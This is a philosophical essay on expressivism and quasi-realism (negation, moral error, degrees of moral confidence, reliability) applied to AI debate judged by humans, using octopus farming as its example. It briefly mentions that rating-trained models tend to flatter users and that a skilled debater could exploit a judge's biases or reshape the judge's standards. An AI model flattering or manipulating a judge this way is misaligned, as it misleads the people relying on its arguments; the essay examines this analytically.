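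Schroeder himself proposes splitting disapproval into a general attitude, which he calls "being for", and something that the person is for. Thinking that octopus farming is wrong, for example, might mean being for blaming people for it. There are now three places for a "not", and someone who thinks the farming isn't wrong is for *not* blaming people for it. This attitude clashes with Judge 1's just as two beliefs can clash, because nobody can both blame people for something and not blame them for it.

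The proposal also explains the little-brother argument. Let α stand for blaming people for lying, and β for blaming people for getting their brothers to lie. Someone who accepts both premises is for

α and (β or not α)

Someone who accepts the premises is for things that can't all happen without β. If they also deny the conclusion, they are for not β as well, so they are for things that can't all happen together. Schroeder needs to assume only that this is a mistake, as it is with inconsistent beliefs or intentions.

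But the little-brother argument is entirely about right and wrong, whereas the octopus argument also has a factual premise. If "Farmed octopuses suffer" expresses a belief and "Octopus farming is wrong" expresses being for something, Schroeder has to say what attitude the two sentences express when someone joins them with "and" or "if". He sees no way to keep his explanation unless every sentence expresses the same kind of attitude. In that case, even believing that octopuses have three hearts would have to be a way of being for something. He admits that this would be surprising, and in *Being for* (2008) he says it is far from clear that expressivism "even could be true". An argument like the first debater's needs an account that explains the clash between norms and also combines norms with facts. Gibbard's pairs combine them easily but leave the clash unexplained, and Schroeder, who does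 explain the clash, struggles to combine it with facts.

Other replies try to avoid this choice. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the problem arises only for the examples expressivists tend to choose. It also argues that some non-moral language has a problem with the same structure, which disappears once we notice hidden quantifiers such as "every" and "some". To illustrate, calling an act "forbidden" might mean that every acceptable way of acting leaves it out, and calling it "permissible" might mean that some acceptable way of acting includes it. The two claims would then contradict each other, because if every acceptable way of acting leaves the act out, none includes it. But an expressivist would still have to explain "acceptable" in terms of attitudes.

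*Non-descriptive negation for normative sentences* draws on how people use words such as "must" and "may" to negotiate what to do. Someone who says that the farm may stay open could be rejecting a demand to close it. This account fits the coordination view and explains why two people clash, but it explains less clearly why one person would be making a mistake by being in both states of mind.

According to hybrid theories, moral claims express beliefs as well as attitudes. On Michael Ridge's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who says that lying is wrong expresses disapproval of anything with a certain property and a belief that lying has it. The validity of a moral argument then depends on the beliefs, which can contradict each other as ordinary beliefs do. But the property varies from person to person. Judge 1 might disapprove of causing suffering for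 the sake of taste, while Judge 2 disapproves only of causing suffering that outweighs people's enjoyment. If Judge 1 believes that octopus farming has the first property and Judge 2 believes that it lacks the second, both beliefs could be true. Ridge can explain why each judge's own views must be consistent, but the disagreement between the judges still has to come from their attitudes.

Some philosophers reply that everyone needs an account of negation, including realists, who have to explain why believing something clashes with believing its opposite. This is reasonable, and expressivists may have to take some clashes between attitudes as basic. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* similarly objects that a rival form of expressivism "must stipulate inconsistency elsewhere". But a theory that takes one clash as basic is better off than one that needs a new basic clash for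 every kind of sentence.

### What a debater could still do

If none of these replies works, the natural conclusion would be that expressivism is false, because the little-brother argument would still be valid. Debaters could continue to expose contradictions. Someone who remained an expressivist would still have some ways to explain what the debaters were doing, but fewer.

Factual claims would contradict each other as they always have, so debaters could still correct a judge who thought that octopuses feel nothing. They could also point out conflicts between the judge's plans. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, contrast plans with desires in this respect. A man can have mixed feelings about courting a woman, but if he plans to court her, he can't sensibly also plan not to. Likewise, a judge might plan never to pay anyone to make an animal suffer for a taste, and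 also plan to order farmed octopus on Friday. If the first debater shows that farmed octopuses suffer, the judge can't carry out both plans and will have to change one. (Some philosophers think that plans conflict only because planning to do something involves believing that you will do it. If so, an expressivist can't use plans as a model for attitudes that clash in their own right, but Schroeder thinks there are powerful arguments against this view.)

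The problem would be worst for debates about what is permissible. Judge 2 may have no plan to eat octopus and just think that people who eat it do nothing wrong. That doesn't conflict with Judge 1's plan to avoid it. Their plans do conflict if Judge 1 plans to blame the farmers and Judge 2 plans not to, but that is Schroeder's proposal again, which we are supposing has failed.

### False claims and insincere ones

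A lie about octopuses is usually both false and insincere, but a claim can be one without the other. A zoologist with a faulty instrument may sincerely report something false, and a fraud who invents a result may happen to be right.

Falsehood and insincerity can occur separately in moral claims too. A quasi-realist who opposes octopus farming will call "Octopus farming is acceptable" false, however sincerely someone says it. A moral claim is insincere if the speaker doesn't have the attitude it expresses. For example, a man who cares nothing for animals might try to impress a vegetarian colleague by telling her that octopus farming is wrong. An emotivist would say he was insincere but said nothing true or false. A quasi-realist who opposes octopus farming would say he told the truth without meaning it.

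If the colleague later sees him order octopus, she has some evidence that he was insincere, because people expect sincere moral claims to come with a motive to act on them. He may instead have meant what he said and been weak-willed. But even if she knew his attitudes for certain, she couldn't infer from them whether octopus farming is wrong. To help a judge decide that, debaters need to be able to refute false moral claims, not just expose insincere ones.

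False factual claims are vulnerable because they have to fit with many other facts. Someone who says that octopuses feel nothing has to explain why injured octopuses guard their wounds, and a strong opponent can keep looking for an observation that doesn't fit the claim. A false moral claim may fit every observation. As the six pairs show, it may not contradict itself either, since a norm that protects no animals is as consistent as one that protects them all. The opponent can refute it only by using other moral claims that the judge accepts, as the first debater tried to do with dogs. If the judge accepts nothing that conflicts with a false moral claim, it may be as easy to defend as a true one. Realists also have this problem, because a moral theory can be consistent and still get the moral facts wrong.

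### Whether an AI debater has attitudes to express

An AI debater can be insincere about morality only if it can have moral attitudes. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current language models don't make moral judgements at all. An AI system with its own ethics would need to work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by applying rules its designers had supplied, with AlphaGo, which found moves that professional Go players went on to study. Lu thinks today's models are like Deep Blue because their moral principles come from their designers and from the people who rated their answers.

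Part of Lu's case is weak. Lu says that current models only seem to make moral judgements, because they are predicting the next piece of text, but also that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. By that standard, the way a model produces its answers can't settle whether it reasons about morality. The better argument is that models can't work out their own principles, but that is a claim about their abilities, and researchers would have to test it. A model's principles coming from other people isn't enough to show that it doesn't reason about morality, since most people's principles came from others too.

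Lu also considers more capable systems that would meet all three conditions. Even these might have no emotions or desires, so emotivism would describe their moral claims poorly. The usual form of cognitivism, on which moral claims express beliefs, might not fit either, because the systems might lack beliefs in the human sense. But Lu follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a plan-like state that organises what an agent does, and thinks an AI system could have intentions without feeling anything. If so, Gibbard's plan-based view would suit AI systems better than Ayer's emotivism.

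Suppose first that an AI debater has no attitudes. Its sentence "Octopus farming is wrong" would still mean something, because the little-brother argument shows that the sentence has to keep its meaning even when the speaker has no disapproval to express. The judge could use it as a premise and look for contradictions. Like a printed leaflet, the debater would be neither sincere nor insincere, but on the quasi-realist view its claim could still be false.

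Now suppose that the system does have plan-like states. It might refuse to write advertisements for octopus farms however users phrase the request, and suggest recipes without octopus unprompted. If a company then had it defend octopus farming in a debate, it would be arguing against a norm that it otherwise follows. This needn't be a lie, because a judge who knows that the company assigns the sides won't take the arguments as a sign of what the system favours. Pérez Carballo and Santorio note that nobody can lie about what they accept for the purposes of a conversation, because presenting yourself as accepting something is already accepting it in that sense. A debater can therefore adopt a moral position for a debate without deceiving anyone, though it can still lie about whether octopuses suffer.

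Insincerity matters more if debaters choose their own answers, because the judge may take the choice as a sign of what the system favours. Researchers can check for insincerity by asking a system for its answer before the debate, as one experiment on debaters' prior beliefs did. But that answer may be poor evidence of a lasting attitude, because models trained on people's ratings tend to flatter the user, as Lu notes. The system's behaviour when given a task, such as writing the advertisement, is probably better evidence.

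A debater might also tell the judge that it has come to care about octopuses. Unlike "Octopus farming is wrong", this is a claim about the system, so it is true or false in the ordinary way, even for an emotivist. The opponent could answer it with a transcript from the day before in which the same system claimed to care just as much about the farmers.

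## Whether the judge can be wrong, or 70 per cent sure

A judge with consistent views may hear every argument the debaters have and still wonder whether the verdict is mistaken. The debaters can't settle this doubt by pointing out a contradiction. A realist will say the judge is wondering what the moral facts are. Quasi-realists need another account, since they want to speak of moral error as freely as everyone else.

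### Blackburn on improving an outlook

"I believe that octopus farming is wrong, but I might be mistaken" is an ordinary thing to say. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, borrows a comparison from Andy Egan. A passenger checks the road and tells the driver that they don't think any cars are coming, but they might be wrong. The passenger's doubt is about whether cars are coming. Blackburn explains moral doubt by starting from qualities he admires in people who form opinions, such as being well informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent. He knows that other people lack some of these qualities and form bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be smug to exempt himself. So when he thinks that he may be wrong about a moral view, he is allowing that a better version of himself, by standards he accepts, would reject it.

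Judge 1 might worry, for example, about knowing very little zoology or having listened impatiently to the second debater. Judge 1 regards both as defects and so can sensibly wonder whether the verdict depends on them.

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn had suggested a similar definition of moral truth, on which a moral claim is true if the attitude it expresses belongs to the set we would have after making every possible improvement to our attitudes. This gives a single answer only if every way of improving leads to the same set, and Judge 1 and Judge 2 might each improve as far as possible and end up with opposite attitudes. Blackburn thought that people who noticed such a split should take it as a sign that the argument wasn't over. He later relied on minimalism about truth, but still explained doubt in terms of improvement.

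### Egan's objection

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), accepts that Blackburn can explain many of our worries about moral error this way. His objection concerns views so basic that no improvement would dislodge them. He calls a view stable if no change that its holder would endorse as an improvement would lead them to abandon it. Applied to the two judges, his argument runs as follows:

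1. On Blackburn's account, when Judge 1 thinks "I might be wrong about octopus farming", Judge 1 is thinking that some improvement might lead them to abandon the view.
2. Suppose Judge 1 believes that the view is stable, so that no improvement would do this.
3. Judge 1 then can't coherently think that the view might be wrong.
4. But Judge 1 can think that Judge 2's view is both stable and wrong. Judge 2 may have started with too little concern for animals, and may never come to see greater concern as an improvement.
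5. Judge 1 therefore has to regard their own stable views as safe from a kind of mistake that Judge 2 can make.

Egan borrows Blackburn's own phrase and calls this "unpardonably smug". Ridge points out that it is also hard to make sense of, because anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can claim the same guarantee. Judge 2 could go through the five steps with the names reversed, but two judges who contradict each other can't both be safe from error.

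### How expressivists have replied

Blackburn answered in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that the judge would *regard* as improvements with changes that *are* improvements. Judge 1's view may survive every change that Judge 1 would welcome, but be overturned by an improvement that Judge 1 would resist. Judge 1 can therefore call the view stable and still allow that it may be wrong.

This blocks the argument as Egan worded it. But Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that critics can restate it, and Ridge agrees. Quasi-realists have promised to explain what state of mind people express when they say "I might be wrong". If improvement no longer means improvement by the speaker's own standards, Blackburn hasn't said what that state is.

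Beddor adds in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that Blackburn's reply makes his account circular. Blackburn says that a false belief can clearly be improved by replacing it with the truth. A fully improved belief must then be true, but only because removing mistakes has become part of what improvement means. Thinking that you may be mistaken would mean thinking that your view might not survive the removal of your mistakes, which is correct but doesn't explain anything. Other expressivists have kept working on the idea. For example, Gamester's *Fallibility without Facts* builds a theory of what makes moral judgements incorrect on Blackburn's suggestion that they may be unstable.

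Ridge's own reply depends on the difference between "would" and "could". He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he allows that it might not, because he hasn't completely ruled out some very strange possibilities. Judge 1 can likewise be confident that no improvement would change the verdict without being certain of it. Someone whose moral judgement Judge 1 trusts deeply might unexpectedly defend octopus farming. By saying "I might be wrong", Judge 1 allows for remote possibilities like this one, whereas the claim that the view is stable is only about what would actually happen.

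Egan could respond by strengthening his definition, so that a view counts as stable only if no possible improvement *could* overturn it. Ridge admits that Judge 1 couldn't then call a view stable and also doubt it. But to call a view stable, Judge 1 would have to be certain of never meeting a good reason to reconsider it, and Ridge thinks nobody should be so dogmatic about a substantive moral view. Ridge is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake, but he knows that able philosophers defend the error theory, on which nothing is good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. If Judge 1 is that dogmatic, Judge 1 is smug, but expressivism isn't the cause.

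This answers the charge of smugness well, but it still explains Judge 1's doubt by what could change Judge 1's mind. A judge who grew up thinking of animals as machines might have a deeper worry, that their whole way of weighing moral reasons is faulty, so that even perfect information and endless reflection would leave them with the wrong view.

Beddor thinks this worry is coherent, and his argument starts with the word "might". On the account he favours, someone who says "It might be raining" is expressing some degree of confidence that it is raining, not describing their evidence. He notes that a dog can think its owner might give it a bone, though it presumably has no beliefs about its evidence. "I might be mistaken" then expresses less than complete confidence in the view. "Even if my view survived every improvement, it might be mistaken" expresses less than complete confidence on the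 supposition that the view survives, which is not contradictory. To explain how someone could remain undecided when no further information could help, Beddor compares it with choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a philosopher, where someone could know everything about both careers and still feel torn.

On Beddor's account, Judge 1 has no special protection from error. It would be odd for Judge 1 to say "I am rationally certain that octopus farming is wrong, but I might be mistaken", and just as odd to say this about how many hearts an octopus has. The account seems better than Blackburn's or Ridge's, because it allows the deeper worry and applies the same rule to moral and factual claims. But Beddor and Ridge both assume that people can be more or less confident of moral claims, which expressivists also have to explain. Ridge says he is trying to reduce two problems to one.

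### When no argument would change the verdict

Suppose the first debater has an opening that no reply can defeat, so Judge 1 will call octopus farming wrong however the debate goes. Even on Blackburn's original account, Judge 1 can still think this verdict is mistaken. Nothing the second debater could say in a few short statements would change it, but a month spent watching octopuses might, or a conversation with someone whose living depends on the farm. Judge 1 may think either experience would improve their outlook. The second debater may also be unable to change the verdict only because the first has exploited a defect, such as Judge 1's dislike of a politician.

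Egan's difficulty arises only if Judge 1 also believes that the verdict would survive all of this. Judge 1 could then still have a small doubt on Ridge's account, and a much larger one on Beddor's. Judge 1 might be sure that nothing would ever change their mind, but only 70 per cent sure that octopus farming is wrong.

Some philosophers are less troubled by Egan's conclusion. Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), argues that the concern becomes manageable once we consider what kind of vice smugness is. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* accepts that expressivists can't coherently think themselves fundamentally mistaken, and treats this as an argument against unhealthy moral scepticism. That is less comforting in AI debate, because if a skilled debater had made a judge's view immovable, the judge would be as safe from doubt as someone who had reached the same view wisely.

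A debater can also change what the judge counts as an improvement. Suppose that Judge 1 already wants to be less easily swayed by pity, and a debater helps. The less pitying judge then decides to ignore animal pain altogether and regards that as a further improvement, though it would have appalled Judge 1 at the start. Ridge notes that Egan's phrase "course of improving changes" leaves open whose standards apply, and he chooses the standards that the person has at the time of each change. By that test, both changes count as improvements, and the judge may approve of both afterwards.

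### Scoring a judge who is 70 per cent sure

Researchers who run debates often ask judges how confident they are, as well as who won. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people judge debates about science-fiction stories that they hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. On each turn, the judge divided 100 per cent between the answers, for instance 70 and 30, and decided whether to continue. When the judge stopped, the score depended on *p*, the probability that the judge had given to the correct answer:

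score = log *p*

The researchers also deducted a little for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, and every other score is negative. The table uses natural logarithms, and its last column gives the average score for a judge whose preferred answer is right 70 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues used base 2, which multiplies each score by about 1.44 but doesn't change which report is best.

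| Probability given to the preferred answer | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

A judge who is 70 per cent confident can expect to score best by reporting 0.7. By exaggerating to 0.9, the judge gains a little if right and loses much more if wrong. Researchers can also check, over many debates, whether answers that judges consider 70 per cent likely are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues found that their judges came fairly close overall but were overconfident when very sure.

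These methods need an agreed answer to each question. Suppose Judge 1 assigns a probability of 0.7 to the claim that octopus farming is wrong. A quasi-realist can say that the judge's score is −0.36 if it is wrong and −1.20 if it isn't. But the researcher can't record either score without taking a side on the moral question, and a designer who calls a verdict correct also takes a side.

The researcher could use a substitute, such as the majority verdict of other judges or Judge 1's own verdict a month later. But Judge 1 would then do best by predicting that verdict, which is different from saying how sure it is about the moral question. For example, someone can be 95 per cent sure that most people will accept octopus farming and still be 70 per cent sure that it is wrong.

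The lack of an agreed outcome also makes it harder to say what moral confidence is. Philosophers sometimes explain confidence in terms of betting. Roughly, someone is 70 per cent confident of rain if they would pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. As Ridge reports, Dreier pointed out that it isn't clear what betting behaviour could go with confidence in a basic moral claim. A ticket that paid out if octopus farming was wrong would be worth something only if the buyer and seller agreed on who would decide whether it was, and then they would be betting on that person's opinion.

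### Why desires seem to have too little structure

If moral judgements are beliefs, Judge 1's 70 per cent is an ordinary degree of belief that octopus farming is wrong. *Metaethical Implications*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, says that moral uncertainty is obviously no problem for this view but is "a real challenge" for non-cognitivists, who deny that moral judgements are beliefs. Michael Smith had set out the challenge in 2002, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*.

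Smith observed that moral judgements vary in how certain people are of them, how important people think the wrong is, and how likely people are to change their minds when they learn something new. In an example from Ridge, someone may be more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. Certainty and importance often differ. Judge 1 might be nearly certain that wasting food is slightly wrong, but only half sure that octopus farming is wrong, while thinking it would be dreadful if it were.

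Desires seem to vary in only two useful ways, in how strong they are and in how stable that strength is. The stability of a desire can represent the stability of a judgement. But that leaves strength to represent both certainty and importance, and a single quantity can't represent both if they vary independently.

Lenman (2003) explains in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* that Smith considers adding desires about desires. Judge 1 might strongly want to have a mild desire to avoid wasting food. The strength of the wanting could then represent certainty, and the strength of the wanted desire importance. Smith objects that nothing prevents us from matching them the other way round, and that a desire someone merely wants to have doesn't yet move them. In a conflict, the stronger wanting would therefore always win, however unimportant its object. But a small chance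 of doing something terrible sometimes rightly outweighs a near certainty of doing something slightly wrong.

### Confidence in what a better judge would want

Lenman replied by combining a desire with an ordinary belief, much as Blackburn had in his account of error. On his proposal, Judge 1 wants to do what an improved version of themselves would want them to do. Judge 1's certainty that octopus farming is wrong is their confidence that this improved self would be against it. The importance Judge 1 gives to the wrong is how strongly opposed Judge 1 thinks the improved self would be. Lenman is quite sure, for instance, that his improved self would like him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it would like him to marry.

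This meets Smith's challenge in the cases he described. Judge 1 actually has the desire to act as the improved self would want, so certainty and importance can both affect what Judge 1 does, as the odds and the size of the prize both matter to someone buying a lottery ticket. If Judge 1 cares more about a good dinner than about acting that way, they may order the octopus anyway, which Lenman would call weakness of will.

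Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, gave a similar answer that refers to an advisor instead of an improved self. For Ridge, someone who calls an action good expresses both support for doing what a certain kind of advisor would recommend and a belief that such an advisor would recommend that action. A judge can be 70 per cent confident of this belief, as with any other. People favour different kinds of advisor. Many would want a well-informed one, but the Muggletonians, a religious sect, thought reason and knowledge were pernicious and might have regarded their fully informed selves as satanic.

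Ridge considers an objection to his account. Judge 1 may favour a compassionate advisor and be almost certain that such an advisor would oppose octopus farming, but be unsure whether compassion is the right quality to look for, which isn't uncertainty about what any advisor would say. Ridge answers that the problem affects only a narrow range of cases, and he doubts that we have a clear common-sense idea of confidence in one's whole conception of the good. But such cases may be less rare in AI debate. When the second debater argues that what people enjoy eating counts for more, it may be trying to make Judge 1 favour a different advisor. Lenman could say that Judge 1 is wondering whether a compassionate self would still value compassion. That helps a little, but a compassionate self probably would still value it, just as a callous self might see no reason to change.

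Ridge later tried to explain a person's confidence in such fundamental judgements by how strongly the judgements motivate them compared with their other motives. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected with the example of falling in love. If Judge 1 falls in love between two debates, the powerful new motive makes all the others weaker by comparison. On this account, Judge 1 then becomes less certain of every fundamental moral view without having heard an argument against any of them. Ridge agreed in 2015 that this would be absurd. He now explains moral judgements partly by intentions to rule out certain standards. He thinks he can measure confidence without comparing it with a person's other motives, but he only sketched how.

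### Degrees of blame and degrees of planning

Another approach makes the attitude more complex instead of adding a belief about an improved self. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some forms of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. As Beddor explains it, judging that octopus farming is wrong is, roughly, approving of blaming people for it. Certainty is how strongly the judge approves of the blame, and importance is how severe the blame is. Judge 1 can then strongly approve of mild blame for wasting food, and moderately approve of severe blame for octopus farming. Expressivists already had a reason to want this kind of structure, because Schroeder's proposal about negation used a similar one.

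But degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. If Judge 1 is 70 per cent sure that octopus farming is wrong, Judge 1 should be 30 per cent sure that it isn't. Approval doesn't obviously work like this. Someone might approve fairly strongly both of blaming the farmers and of letting them off. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* explains moral uncertainty by such mixed feelings, which Spinoza compared to doubt. This explanation has the advantage that being torn is a familiar part of moral uncertainty, but it isn't easy to see why someone who is torn should have degrees of confidence that add up to 100 per cent.

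In 2019, Julia Staffel examined whether expressivists can borrow the usual arguments for obeying the laws of probability. One such argument concerns accuracy. Suppose that a judge gives 0.7 to "Octopus farming is wrong" and also 0.7 to "Octopus farming is not wrong". One of these claims is true and the other false, so we can measure the judge's inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each number from 1 for the true claim and from 0 for the false one:

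0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58

A judge who gave 0.5 to both claims would have a total of 0.5, which is better whichever claim is true. A quasi-realist can say that one of the two claims is true, in the minimal sense, but must also explain why the strength of an attitude should be close to a truth value.

Beddor tries to explain the numbers by replacing approval with planning. On his view, Judge 1's certainty that octopus farming is wrong is the degree to which Judge 1 plans to blame people for it. Like beliefs, plans have to be consistent, and people don't usually reconsider them. Beddor offers two theories of what it is to plan something to a degree.

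On one theory, plans are a kind of belief. Judge 1 is 70 per cent confident that they will blame the farmers, and this confidence disposes them to try. The disposition matters because a student who believes an oracle's prediction that they will fail an exam isn't planning to fail. Judge 1's confidence is an ordinary degree of belief, so it should obey the laws of probability. But Judge 1 might be certain that octopus farming is wrong and still doubt that they could bring themselves to blame a friend who owns a farm. Their confidence that they will blame the friend then seems to be the wrong measure of their moral certainty, unless Beddor can find a disposition to blame that the friendship doesn't affect.

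On the other theory, planning consists of dispositions, such as looking for ways to carry out the plan and not reconsidering it. Dispositions come in degrees. A very fragile statue, for example, would break under most knocks and falls. Similarly, Judge 1 plans to degree 0.7 to blame the farmers if Judge 1 would show the relevant dispositions in 70 per cent of some range of situations. Simon Goldstein has argued that a rational person's plans, measured this way, would obey the laws of probability. Beddor finds the argument promising but acknowledges that much of it is open to debate.

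Either way, "I fully plan to blame people who farm octopuses, but I'm not sure that it's wrong" should sound incoherent, and it isn't clear that it does. Beddor replies that most people would find the remark puzzling, and that every expressivist has the same trouble with "I fully disapprove of it, but I'm not sure that it's wrong". He is probably right about that, but showing that other expressivists share the problem doesn't solve it.

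The accounts give different meanings to the same report from Judge 1.

| Account | What it is for Judge 1 to be 70 per cent sure that octopus farming is wrong |
|---|---|
| Moral judgements are beliefs | Believing to degree 0.7 that octopus farming is wrong |
| Lenman | Being 70 per cent confident that an improved Judge 1 would be against it |
| Ridge in 2003 | Being 70 per cent confident that the kind of advisor Judge 1 favours would oppose it |
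| Sepielli | Approving to degree 0.7 of blaming people for it |
| Beddor, if plans are beliefs | Being 70 per cent confident of blaming people for it, in a way that guides action |
| Beddor, if plans are dispositions | Showing the dispositions of someone who plans to blame people for it in 70 per cent of the relevant situations |

These accounts differ on what a debater has achieved by raising the figure to 90 per cent. For Lenman, Judge 1 has become more confident of a prediction, which a researcher could partly test by giving Judge 1 more information and time and then asking again. For Sepielli, Judge 1 now approves more strongly of blaming the farmers. If plans are dispositions, Judge 1 would now be ready to blame them in a wider range of situations.

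On any of these accounts, a single figure can also reflect different doubts. One judge might be 70 per cent sure that farmed octopuses suffer and certain that farming them is wrong if they do. Another might be certain that they suffer but only 70 per cent sure that this makes the farming wrong. If neither has any other objection to the farms, both will report 0.7. Judges who record their factual findings separately could give a probability for each part. If zoologists settled whether octopuses suffer, the researcher could then score the judges' answers to that question in the usual way.

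## Whether debate can be said to track moral truth

A designer can explain why debate might get the right answer about whether octopuses suffer, because suffering leaves evidence that debaters can cite. If she tells customers that debate also gets moral questions right, she should be able to explain that too, but critics of quasi-realism think she can't.

A designer can't avoid explaining why debate would track moral truth by saying that truth is a modest notion. Golub observes in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge* (2017) that minimalists apply their account of truth to every subject. If it excused people from explaining why their moral beliefs are mostly true, it would also excuse them from explaining why they are good at telling how hot things are. But it makes sense to ask why they are good at this, and a good answer is that people can feel heat and that ancestors who misjudged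 it probably left fewer descendants. Golub takes the example from Jamie Dreier, who wants a general explanation that covers beliefs about temperature instead of a separate defense of each one. A designer who gave a moral argument for each of debate's verdicts would show that she agreed with them, but not why debate kept reaching conclusions she agreed with.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street first raised the problem for realists in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006). She starts from evolution's influence on what people value. Parents who cared about their children had more children who survived, so most people now care about their children. Realists think that some values are correct whatever anyone feels, and Street asks how evolution's influence relates to those values. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were mostly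 correct. If they are related, realists have to say how. They might say that our ancestors did better by noticing moral truths, but Street thinks this is bad science, because devoted parents would have had more surviving children whether or not devotion was really good.

In "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery" (2011), Street applied the argument to quasi-realists such as Blackburn and Gibbard, who want to say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Judge 1 and Judge 2 could agree that some things are wrong whatever people think, but disagree about which things. They would then share the idea of a moral truth that doesn't depend on attitudes, and Street asks why attitudes shaped by evolution should match that truth. There are countless consistent sets of values, and we evolved to hold one of them. She argues that we have no more reason to expect ours to be correct than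 someone with one lottery ticket among millions has to expect to win.

In *We can believe quasi-realism*, Lillehammer and Moller (2025) set out the familiar worry that quasi-realists who manage to say everything realists say will turn into realists. Street complains that they will also take on the realists' mystery. Quasi-realists could reply that "wrong whatever anyone thinks" is only another moral claim. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take it to be a claim about the nature of morality, and that quasi-realists can't plausibly explain how so many people got this wrong. But even if the reply were right, it wouldn't help much, since Street could still ask why people's moral claims, including this one, are mostly true.

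The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone with a lottery ticket knows that every ticket has the same chance, but nobody has shown that a set of values on which people should spend their lives counting blades of grass is as likely to be correct as one on which they should avoid causing pain. Most people would say that it is far less likely, but they would be relying on their own values, and Street doubts that they are entitled to do that.

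### Gibbard and Dreier

In his reply, "How Much Realism?" (2011), Gibbard thinks they are entitled to. Golub reports that Gibbard and Blackburn both defend our reliability by pointing to the judgements we are surest of, such as that nobody can have a reason to torture children for fun. If evolution led people to think so, it led them to a truth. Gibbard suggests that anyone who wants more than this has misunderstood what such claims express. He had argued in *Thinking How to Live* that planners have to trust their ability to plan correctly. A woman who decides to stop buying octopus, but thinks her decisions are no better than random, has a reason to reopen this decision and every later one.

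Golub objects that Gibbard's argument answers a different question. In the version of the challenge that he and Dreier discuss, everyone accepts that our moral beliefs are mostly true, and the question is how that came about. Gibbard's argument is also hard to extend to AI debate, because planning requires people to trust their own judgement but not to consult a debate.

Dreier tried to show that there is no coincidence to explain. In "Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence" (2012), he imagines a language that develops in stages. At first its speakers can describe things but have no words for voicing their likes and dislikes. They gradually acquire such words, then ways to combine them into longer sentences, until they have a moral language like ours. They never commit themselves to anything beyond the attitudes they began with. Dreier thinks those attitudes raise no question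 of coincidence. A villager who recoils from an octopus farm may have to defend her reaction, but she doesn't have to explain how it came to match something else. He concludes that adding words to express these attitudes can't have created a coincidence.

Golub agrees about the words but thinks the problem was there from the start. By minimalist standards, the villager's disapproval is already a belief that the farm is wrong, even if she can't yet express it. That belief is true or false, so we can ask how villagers came to have mostly true moral beliefs.

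Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, support Golub by distinguishing having an attitude from endorsing it. Someone may reject an attitude that their brain chemistry gives them, or find the arguments for an attitude utterly convincing and still be unable to feel it. For a quasi-realist, to think an attitude true is to endorse it, so the attitudes people have can differ from those they think true. If the two generally coincide, that needs explaining. They could differ in a debate judge who turned against a cause out of dislike for a politician, and who would disown that attitude on learning where it came from.

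### An explanation without tracking

Golub's own answer begins with what moral thought is for. People have beliefs about temperature because it was useful to detect temperature. According to Blackburn and Gibbard, people have moral beliefs because it was useful to coordinate their attitudes. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have detected wrongness, so it would be a mistake to expect moral beliefs to have the same kind of explanation as beliefs about temperature. Astrologers can't give this answer, because astrological thinking plausibly comes from mental habits that serve to detect things, such as the causes of events. They therefore have to explain how the stars influence what they believe.

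Golub thinks quasi-realists can say a good deal about why moral beliefs are mostly true. People judge moral questions better when they know the relevant facts, think carefully and aren't biased. They also evolved to dislike pain and like reciprocity. Since pain is bad and reciprocity is good, it is unsurprising that people with those tendencies got many other moral questions right. A critic will say that this leaves the match between the tendencies and the truth unexplained. Golub replies that the critic is still thinking of morality as if it were a kind of perception.

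This is a reasonable defence of quasi-realism. A designer who accepts it could call debate reliable, but she couldn't say that it detects wrongness the way a thermometer detects heat. Golub also admits in passing that other tendencies could have coordinated people equally well, so much depends on the values people happened to start with.

Sinclair and Chamberlain think quasi-realists can go further. They ask why a *method* of forming moral beliefs should be reliable, as opposed to why the beliefs people now hold are mostly true. For debate, the claim to explain is this:

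Generally, if a debate ends with the verdict that p, then p

Their explanation has three parts, which come out as follows for debates about farming animals:

1. Whether it is wrong to farm an animal for its taste depends on whether the animal suffers.
2. Debate generally makes judges aware of whether the animal suffers.
3. Judges who are aware of this generally condemn the farming if the animal suffers and accept it if not.

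If all of this is right, the verdicts are generally true, and not by luck, because the judges respond to suffering, which is what makes the farming wrong. Sinclair and Chamberlain would even let the designer say that Judge 1 thinks octopus farming is wrong *because* it is wrong. The designer would be using "because it is wrong" to refer to the feature that she thinks makes the farming wrong, so her explanation would be that Judge 1 condemned it because the animals suffer. This is probably as close to truth-tracking as a quasi-realist can get.

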